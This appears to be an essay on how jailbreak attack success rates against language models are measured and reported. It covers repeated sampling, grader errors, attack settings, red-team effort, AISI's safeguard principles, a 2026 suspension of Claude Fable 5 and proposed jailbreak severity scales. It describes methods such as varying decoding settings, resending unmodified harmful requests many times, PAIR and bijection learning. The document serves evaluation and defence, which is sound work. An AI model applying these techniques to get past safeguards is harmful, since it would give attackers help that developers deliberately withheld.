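The main case study is a 2023 paper in which Huang, Gupta and colleagues introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. The jailbreak leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported an attack success rate of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. They concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

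For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses. A scoring model picked the most promising one for the grader to judge. GCG ran for 500 steps and then generated a single response using its final string. The 89% therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single response does. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 98% of the time.

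Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful on a goal if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate strings worked. That would equalise the number of responses, but not the number of queries. GCG would have used 256,000 queries per goal before its one graded response, by Nasr and colleagues' count for an attack of this type. Whether testers should equalise responses, queries or computing time depends on what they want to claim. The published figures don't show which attack is better.

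Huang and colleagues had also claimed that certain settings make models more vulnerable. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues ran their experiment at higher temperatures, which make the choice of words more random. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR hardly changed, but the share of goals met at least once in 49 attempts rose. On the smaller 7B model, the one-attempt ASR rose more clearly. The chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to a small chance, which is often enough for an attacker with 49 attempts.

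### Asking the same thing fifty times

If repetition accounts for so much, an elaborate jailbreak should have to beat plain repetition to be called effective. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, with about 50 attempts per goal. For their baseline, they sent each original request unmodified, but only once. The baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 31%.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses succeeded. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, plus or minus 4 points, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

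There are reasons to be cautious about the 83%. By their own standard, Chouldechova and colleagues can't compare it directly with the 88%, as they acknowledge, because they used a different grader from Chu and colleagues. A temperature of 2.0 is also very high (Huang and colleagues stopped at 1.0), and many of the 160 requests were not very harmful.

Nguyen and colleagues later ran a similar test with fewer of these problems. They sent 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In their main benchmark, none of the 50 had succeeded on a single unmodified attempt. After 100 attempts, half had succeeded by the lowest of the graders' counts, and about 42% by an informal manual check. They recommend giving the baseline as many attempts as the attack, so if a jailbreak gets five responses per goal, the tester should also send the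 unmodified request five times.

These results show a flaw in the method of comparison that can affect tests of any model whose answers vary between attempts. They don't indicate how today's models behave, because Meta released Llama 2 in 2023.

### Why one figure cannot stand for a curve

Two of the imaginary models described earlier have an ASR of 1% when each goal is attempted once. On the first, every goal has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, so the ASR rises to 63% after a hundred attempts. On the second, one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, so the ASR stays at 1%.

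Under the stricter rule in *The Great Pretender*, the ASR after K independent attempts is the average of pᵢ^K over all goals, where pᵢ is the chance that a single attempt at goal i succeeds. Uneven still scores 1% at a hundred attempts, but Even scores almost zero. So Uneven looks far safer than Even, equally safe, or less safe, depending on which ASR the tester reports. A developer can also repair Uneven by fixing its failure on a single goal, which wouldn't help Even much.

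The ranking of real attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request did worse than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, with one attempt on GPT-4.1-mini. By 15 attempts the random attack had overtaken ADV-LLM, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

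The curve need not stay unknown, provided the testers record how many attempts succeeded for each goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk* describes the spread of pᵢ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts this leads to

1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^a

where n is the number of attempts the testers made, N is the larger number they want to know about, and a describes how many goals have a very small chance of success. From 100 attempts per goal, this method predicted the ASR at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Simply putting each goal's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gave an error of 12 points. That simpler method assumes that any goal with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but a goal with p = 0.5% will often fail 100 times in a row and will almost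 certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

These predictions hold for one combination of attack, model, grader and goals. They also depend on the attempts being independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from failure.

### Goals that are not harmful

An attack success rate (ASR) can be meaningless if the test requests are poorly chosen, because models may comply with them without any attack. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. Models complied with between 31% and 52% of the unmodified requests, and with 80% or more in some categories.

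Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as a question about using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten "political activities" requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. Several were only questions about whether the model was able to do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks in this category reached their highest success rate, over 80%, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. That figure is weak evidence that anyone got those models to break the ban.

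Comparisons between categories have a further problem, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests. A model may do worse on hate speech than on crime only because the hate speech requests were easier to get past its safeguards. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category were a fair sample of what users send, but it would then describe ordinary use and wouldn't show that the model is inherently weaker in one area.

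### How grader errors change the rate

Suppose a test takes one response per goal, and the attack truly succeeds on a share α of the goals. The grader has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. It therefore marks TPR × α of the goals correctly as successes. The attack failed on the remaining 1 − α, and the grader marks FPR × (1 − α) of the goals as successes by mistake. Adding the two gives

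expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the example Chouldechova and colleagues give, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Yet one appears to have an ASR of 60% and the other 46%. These figures imply the error rates in the first two rows below. The other rows apply a fairly good grader to systems that rarely fail:

| True rate | TPR | FPR | Expected ASR |
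|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 5.4% |
| 0% | 90% | 5% | 5.0% |

In the third row, about 85% of the reported successes are grader errors. A new safeguard that halved the true rate, from 1% to 0.5%, would lower the reported rate by less than half a point. The better a model's safeguards are, the more its ASR depends on the grader's false positives, so these errors matter most for the strongest claims of robustness.

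A grader's false positives inflate the success rate more when each goal gets more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, if errors are independent, a grader with a 1% false positive rate would mark about 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 attempts each, even if no attempt succeeded. Validating a grader on single responses is therefore not enough if the published rate counts a goal as a success when any one of many attempts is marked successful.

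Using the same grader for every model, as several benchmarks do, doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the grader's error rates can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a jailbreak study in which two graders often mistook one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Error rates can also vary between jailbreaks. Attacks that confuse a model with strings of nonsense may produce more garbled answers, which some graders count as successes.

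### Correcting for the grader

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a classic estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests graded by language models and adds a confidence interval. The grader's error rates are estimated from a set of answers that people have labelled.

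When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimated false positive rate can change the corrected figure substantially. In the 1% example, an ASR of 5.85% is corrected to 1% if the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly. If the tester estimated the false positive rate from the labelled answers as 4%, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, and at 6% it would be below zero. Estimating a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the method also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, since TPR − FPR is then small. Testers can reuse one set of labels for several models only if they assume that the grader makes errors at the same rates on each, an assumption that Chouldechova and colleagues question.

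### Four recommendations

For anyone who wants to compare ASRs, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend the following:

1. Define clearly what the test measures, for example with a probabilistic threat model.
2. Define estimands precisely, and choose ones that are comparable and would support the intended claim.
3. Check that complying with each test request would really count as a success under the stated criterion.
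4. Measure and report the grader's performance separately for each target model and each jailbreak, where relevant, and correct the ASRs if the differences are large.

Most of these recommendations require little more than careful thought and a page of text, but the fourth requires much more work. A study the size of Chu and colleagues', with 17 jailbreaks and eight models, has 136 combinations, and few research teams could label enough responses for all of them. A realistic minimum might be to check the combinations behind the main claims.

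Testers also need to keep detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse. A reader can't convert one final percentage into another, so they need the outcome of every attempt at every goal to compute all the rates in the four-goal example above.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies and avoided comparing numbers between papers whose protocols measured different quantities. They found no protocol in their sources that covered several aspects of safety and that developers or evaluators had applied consistently across leading models. They ask evaluators to decide before testing which numbers of attempts they will report.

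### Reporting the spread over attack settings

Most jailbreaks have settings, such as the choice of template or the number of rounds of revision, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ask authors to list every setting they tried and give the ASR for each, along with the best and the mean. They add two measures:

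Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

Union Coverage = share of goals on which at least one setting succeeded

A VSM near 0 means the best result is typical, and a VSM near 1 means most settings do much worse than the best one. In the four-goal example, the VSM is 0.17 and Union Coverage is 75%.

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. The first, PAIR, uses a language model to revise its requests over several rounds. They ran it in nine settings, using three templates and up to three rounds. The second, bijection learning, disguises requests in a code, and they ran it in 36 settings.

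| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, a developer who saw only the result for the most successful setting would think that 17% of the requests were vulnerable to bijection learning, but 43% were vulnerable to at least one setting.

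Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is worth reporting, but they argue that an attacker doesn't have to choose one setting, and that different settings succeed on different requests. This seems right, and it means that the best ASR is too low a figure for a competent attacker. It also answers the possible objection that the best ASR is the right one to report because such an attacker will use the best settings. Readers can't work out Union Coverage from the tables of settings that some papers already publish, because these tables give a rate for each setting without showing which requests succeeded.

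The two measures depend heavily on which settings are included. On Mistral-7B, six of the 36 settings produced about 69% of bijection learning's successes. Over those six alone, the mean ASR is about 66% and the VSM falls from 0.80 to 0.19. Authors could make an attack look erratic by adding settings that hardly work, or consistent by leaving them out. VSMs from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers cover similar ranges of settings, because otherwise the estimands differ.

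Union Coverage has the weakness that Chouldechova and colleagues found in Generation Exploitation. Testing 36 settings also means making 36 attempts, and some requests might have succeeded if the tester had run the best setting 36 times. Maple and colleagues don't report that baseline, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from varying the settings and how much from repeated attempts. Their evidence is also limited to two attacks and small open models, since testing every setting on a commercial model would be expensive. The request to publish results for each setting is still sound, and it takes little extra work when researchers have already run the tests.

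### Red teaming that only looks for examples

Many red-teamers look for failures that nobody has thought of rather than trying to measure anything. A list of working jailbreaks is useful to a developer whatever the success rate. Requiring a distribution of goals and a validated grader could slow this work for no benefit.

Chouldechova and colleagues agree, describing such red teaming as a kind of "existence proof" and saying that their argument applies mainly to attack success rates that someone might want to compare. One working jailbreak refutes the claim that a safeguard can't be broken, and a person can confirm that it worked by reading the response. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues on twelve defences are existence proofs, even though their success rates don't form a ranking.

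The exemption ends when someone turns the results into a percentage and draws a conclusion from it. A developer who says that red-teamers succeeded in 40% of attempts before a new filter and 5% afterwards is making a measurement, whatever the red-teamers intended. If they tried their best ideas before the filter was added and weaker ones afterwards, the drop may have little to do with the filter.

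A search that finds nothing is harder to classify. "No universal jailbreak was found in N hours" contains no success rate, but developers offer it as evidence that such jailbreaks are rare or hard to find, and this inference depends on who searched and how. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises Chouldechova and colleagues for a purely qualitative diagnosis that doesn't quantify the gap in the evidence or identify where more data would close it. If the true success rate is 1%, a tester who tries a random sample of 300 goals has about a 5% chance of seeing no successes, so a clean result is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. But no similar calculation turns hours of searching into a limit on the success rate when red-teamers follow their hunches instead of sampling at random.

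## The view that reports should give the attacker's effort and the severity of the result

Developers of large language models no longer expect their safeguards to withstand every attacker. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, and that people will probably find universal ones too. If that is right, reporting only whether a model's safeguards can be broken does not distinguish one model from another. People who hold the third view therefore want reports to state how much effort a break takes and how much harm it permits, since both differ between models.

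Supporters of this view want reports to include sentences like this invented one: "Two specialists who knew how the filters worked took 40 hours to find a jailbreak that unlocked most cyberattack requests, and the answers would have sped up an expert's work." This is less flattering than a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak, but it's much easier to use.

Security researchers have reason to be wary of measuring robustness by the attacker's effort. Athalye and colleagues refused to call an image defence more robust just because an attack on it took ten seconds instead of one, which was sensible, since anyone can wait ten seconds. But many would-be attackers don't have forty hours of a specialist's time, so a safeguard that takes that long to break probably stops some of them. How many it stops depends on the attackers, so testing the model alone can't determine the number.

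### Hours, attempts and dollars

Red-teamers can report their effort in hours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. CNAS also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, released in June. AISI needed only hours to develop a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5, and days to extend it to multi-turn work in which the model carries out a long task as an agent.

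These two results don't show which model has the better safeguards. CNAS does not call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, and Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one. The Fable 5 result does show how much the number of permitted turns matters, because the same team needed hours for one kind of use and days for the other. Both times are also elapsed times, so six hours could mean six hours of work by one red-teamer or 60 by a team of ten.

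In January 2026, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. That is about 116 attempts an hour, so either programs made many of the attempts or people sent many small variations. A reader who saw only the hours might not realize this.

Effort figures also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI developed a new attack method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find. The 1,700-hour figure comes from attackers who didn't have this method. An effort figure therefore needs a date and a description of the methods the attackers tried.

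FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, prefers to measure the attacker's effort in dollars. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. Each attack combined publicly documented techniques. To count as universal, an attack had to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity.

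| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Experts guided a third of the attacks, and those attacks produced 86% of the universal jailbreaks on Grok and 93% of those on Gemini. So the price of a jailbreak depends a good deal on whether it includes the experts' time as well as the computing.

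The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for this kind of search. It doesn't mean that $15,000 would buy a jailbreak of Fable 5, or that no cheaper method exists. AISI's specialists made progress against the same model within hours, although they may have accepted a narrower jailbreak and may have faced an earlier version of the safeguards. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, since a model that passes has only withstood techniques that anyone can look up.

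### AISI's five steps

In February 2025 AISI published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* along with a template of questions for developers to answer. The AI Security Institute summarises the principles as five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The developer turns a usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from doing so. The requirement should also name the threat actors the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them.
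2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep threat actors from getting access at all, and some keep the others effective over time. Protection against theft of the model is a separate subject.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Red-teamers may attack all of them together or one at a time, and third parties should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
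4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down the justification. AISI sees value in showing this to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

Effort figures become useful once the developer has set a requirement that names the threat actor the safeguards must stop. A hundred hours of failed attempts by specialists is good evidence that the safeguards would stop curious amateurs, but rather poor evidence that they would stop a state's hacking unit. To match a red team to a threat actor, readers need to know how skilled the red-teamers were, how long they had, what access they had to the system and what they knew of the safeguards. Setting the requirement before testing also makes it harder for a developer to look at the results and then choose a threat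 actor who would have failed.

Some of the five conditions fit into these steps. The attacker's knowledge of the defence belongs with the assumptions in the first step, and the second step produces the description that a fully informed red team would want to read. The third step distinguishes red-teaming from static tests and automated attacks. A grader can also judge answers against a written requirement, though one as broad as "prevent cyberattacks" doesn't settle how to grade any of the borderline answers.

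The five steps do not explicitly mention query budgets or turns. A developer could state a requirement, list the safeguards, hire an outside red team and publish a justification even if the tests allowed only one message per conversation. The steps are only an outline, so developers need the paper's best practices and the template's questions for this kind of detail.

AISI also lets developers withhold commercially sensitive details of their safeguards from some parties. This is reasonable, but the public may then not know what the red team knew, even if an outside reviewer does.

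### From red-team hours to misuse deterred

Suppose a red team reports that an attack took 40 hours. A company deciding whether to release the model still needs to know whether 40 hours is enough. AISI worked on this question with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The paper presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

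As AISI explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer first has red-teamers estimate how much effort a malicious person would need to evade the safeguards and misuse the model. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the red-teamers evaluate components separately. The developer then combines the results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow such a person down.

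That estimate goes into an "uplift model", which estimates how much real-world misuse the added effort deters. The model also requires evidence from capability tests about how dangerous the AI system's help would be, and evidence from threat modelling about who might misuse it and how. The output is a risk estimate that the developer can compare with a limit set in advance.

As a much simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people a year want a model's help with some kind of attack. Threat modellers think 900 of them would give up after a day of trying, 90 would keep going for up to a month, and ten would continue for a year. Safeguards that take an hour to evade would deter almost nobody, while those that take a week would deter 900 people and those that take two months would deter 990. The developer then multiplies the number of people who remain by the chance that the model's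 help turns a failed attack into a successful one, and by the harm such an attack would do.

In this example, raising the effort from one week to three deters nobody new, while raising it from an hour to two days deters 900 people. The value of an extra hour depends on how patient the attackers are, which is the part of the calculation with the least evidence. Developers can measure a red team's hours quite well, but they can't survey the people they're worried about. Those people may also be slower than the red team because they have less skill, or faster because there are more of them.

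The attacker's effort per question also depends on the kind of jailbreak. An attacker who spends 100 hours on a universal jailbreak and uses it for 200 questions spends half an hour per question. If each question instead needed its own narrow jailbreak, and each took five hours, the same 200 questions would take 1,000 hours. A report that gives the effort for a single jailbreak should therefore also state how many requests it unlocked.

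The effort an attack requires can fall sharply after release, because once somebody posts a working jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. In the safety case, the developer therefore estimates risk continuously during deployment, for instance through repeated evaluations or a programme that pays people to report jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

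AISI describes this as one path among several. A developer might argue instead that its model would pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or society might harden the likely targets, such as critical infrastructure. But the safety case gives the clearest reason to want an effort figure.

### Predicting the number of attempts

Attempts are easier to count than hours, and evaluators can sometimes predict how many an attacker would need. Budget@t is the predicted number of attempts per goal needed to raise the attack success rate (ASR) to a chosen level t. It follows from the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, which assumes that p, the chance of success per attempt, has a beta distribution across goals, with parameters a and b.

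For large N, this gives

1 − ASR(N) ≈ c × N^(−a), where c = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The reason for the shape is that after N attempts, the goals still standing are mostly those with p below about 1/N. In a beta distribution, the share of goals with such small chances shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). A small a means that many goals are very hard, so the ASR climbs slowly.

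Testers who have made n attempts per goal know ASR(n) and can estimate a from the number of successes on each goal. Dividing the equation for N by the equation for n removes c. Setting ASR(N) equal to t and solving for N then gives

Budget@t = n × [(1 − ASR(n)) / (1 − t)]^(1/a)

In the researchers' simulation of 159 goals, with a = 0.4 and b = 4, the ASR is about 9% at one attempt and 74% at a hundred. To reach 90%, an attacker would need about 100 × (0.26 / 0.10)^2.5, or roughly 1,100 attempts per goal. Reaching 99% would take about 345,000. Halving the share of goals still unachieved multiplies the number of attempts needed by 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

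The answer is very sensitive to a, especially for high targets. Here is the same calculation with an ASR of 74% at a hundred attempts and three values of a:

| a | Attempts to reach 90% | Attempts to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,400 | 5,200,000 |
| 0.4 | 1,100 | 345,000 |
| 0.5 | 680 | 68,000 |

A tester who estimated a as 0.4, give or take 0.1, could say something useful about the 90% level but almost nothing about the 99% level. A more precise estimate of a mostly requires more goals. In the simulation, estimates from 50 attempts per goal were almost as good as those from 1,000, whereas their variance is inversely proportional to the number of goals.

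The researchers tested their predictions by extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, a factor of ten. The 345,000 attempts in the example require extrapolating by a factor of more than 3,000. That figure also depends on every goal having some chance of success, however small, because under a beta distribution the ASR always approaches 100% eventually. If a safeguard makes 2% of the goals impossible, the ASR can't reach 99% with any number of attempts.

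Budget@t fails for the safeguards with the best results, because *a* cannot be estimated if no attempt at any goal succeeds. It also leaves out any penalty for getting caught. If a provider closes an account after 20 blocked requests, 1,100 attempts at one goal require 55 accounts, and getting the accounts may well be harder than making the attempts.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a dispute over the severity of one jailbreak took a leading commercial model offline for more than two weeks.

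Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers that block suspicious requests.

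The robustness claim made at release was a fuller version of the N-hours sentence. Anthropic restated it on 12 June, saying that its own teams, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that the tests showed the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model.

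The 12 June statement gives the scale of the effort and names some of those involved. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards", without saying how broadly. It doesn't give the number of testers or their skill, what they knew about the classifiers, how many queries and turns they had, or how anyone graded the results. The model card gave more detail, including AISI's times. Including that detail in the statement would have helped readers understand that "no universal jailbreak" was compatible with a specialist team getting past the safeguards in some way within hours.

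Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and their report reached the government. CNAS mentions similar reports from several other companies. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees. CNAS calls the directive the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

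The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to CNAS, the administration called the source a "highly credible trusted partner", and the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

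Most outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* covers an open letter to the administration from nearly 150 security leaders, organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Stamos said Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings and wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. Other people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on the model writing "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a vulnerability. Security teams use these programs to understand a flaw before fixing it, but attackers can also build on them.

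The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

By then, Anthropic's testers had found the same vulnerabilities with weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models that Anthropic listed could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

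This is good evidence that the published examples were not very harmful, which the claim about thousands of hours could not show. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could produce, because the researchers may have asked for less than the model would have given them. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to the Mythos class, but it made that assessment itself and had an interest in getting its model back on the market. It also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but that judgement is about the safeguards as a whole, not the Amazon jailbreak.

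Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is another robustness figure without its test conditions. Anthropic doesn't state how many cases it tried, or whether the testers changed the technique in response to the new classifier. If they only replayed the original technique, the figure comes from a static test. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

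### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

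Four axes determine the level:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist, including other AI models. Output that would speed up an expert scores 4, the maximum. If only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to pick it out, the score is lower.
- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. It scores 0 if it works on only a single vulnerability.
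- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little work and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. The skill in question is skill with language models, since capability gain already covers skill in hacking.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

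The assessor adds the four scores and looks up the level. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. The assessor may not lower the final level but may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak with the same output would be rated CJS-0.

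By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak's capability gain was zero, so it would be rated CJS-0 however broad or easy it was. An official who thought Fable 5 was doing something other models couldn't do would have to rate it higher. The scale might have shortened the argument in June without settling it, because both sides would have known to compare Fable 5 with other models.

The scale captures the five conditions only in part. It is shown here beside four axes that CNAS proposed on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic published its first outline:

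| Condition | CJS scale | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Specialist knowledge needed to obtain the technique (discoverability) | How many people can obtain or reproduce it (diffusion) |
| Query budget | Lower score if the attacker needs many retries (ease of weaponization) | Nothing |
| Turns | Nothing, except that working on a single prompt raises the score | Single-turn, multi-turn or long agentic tasks (depth) |
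| Human or automated attackers | Skill needed with language models (ease of weaponization) | Skill of the groups able to use it (diffusion) |
| Grading method | Quality of the output (capability gain), with no grading procedure | Danger of the output (unlocks), with no grading procedure |

CNAS's fourth axis, universality, corresponds to breadth. CNAS's depth axis clearly improves on the draft scale, since AISI's experience with Fable 5 suggests that jailbreaking a model for one message is quite different from jailbreaking it for a long agentic task.

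Neither scheme replaces the five conditions. Both rate jailbreaks that somebody has found, so they don't apply when a search finds none, which is when developers make their strongest robustness claims. A CJS level is most useful when reported with the effort spent, for example "in 300 hours, testers found two jailbreaks at CJS-1 and none above."

### Objections and the Frontier Model Forum's version

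The moving baseline is the most debatable part of the scale. It makes sense for a single incident, because an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that yields what a free tool already provides. But it makes one company's severity scores depend on every other company's safeguards. If attackers can get the same help from a weaker competitor for $58, a jailbreak of the stronger model may score low on capability gain, even though the stronger model has not changed. Falling scores could therefore mean that safeguards are improving or that dangerous help has become easier to get elsewhere.

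Adding up the scores is questionable too. As long as capability gain is above zero, a high score for discoverability can make up for a low one for capability gain, so two jailbreaks with the same total may need very different responses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with three established systems from software security: CVSS, which scores how severe a vulnerability is; EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it; and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide what to do about it. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood of exploitation in one score, and Anthropic proposes to base its response on that score.

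Earlier jailbreak scores were based on other factors. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, scores a jailbreak out of ten, with 25% of the weight on the share of vendors whose models it affects, 15% on the share of models, 30% on how many subjects it works for and 30% on the fidelity of the answers. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the example of a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95. The formula does not include what existing tools can do, so a jailbreak could score highly on it and still be CJS-0.

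Other critics are more concerned with what happens to the reports than with the scoring. Anthropic has opened a programme on the platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, while its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is much more restricted. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside pressure explains the difference better than severity does. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take over some of the developers' work by reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on models from across the industry and assessing its severity.

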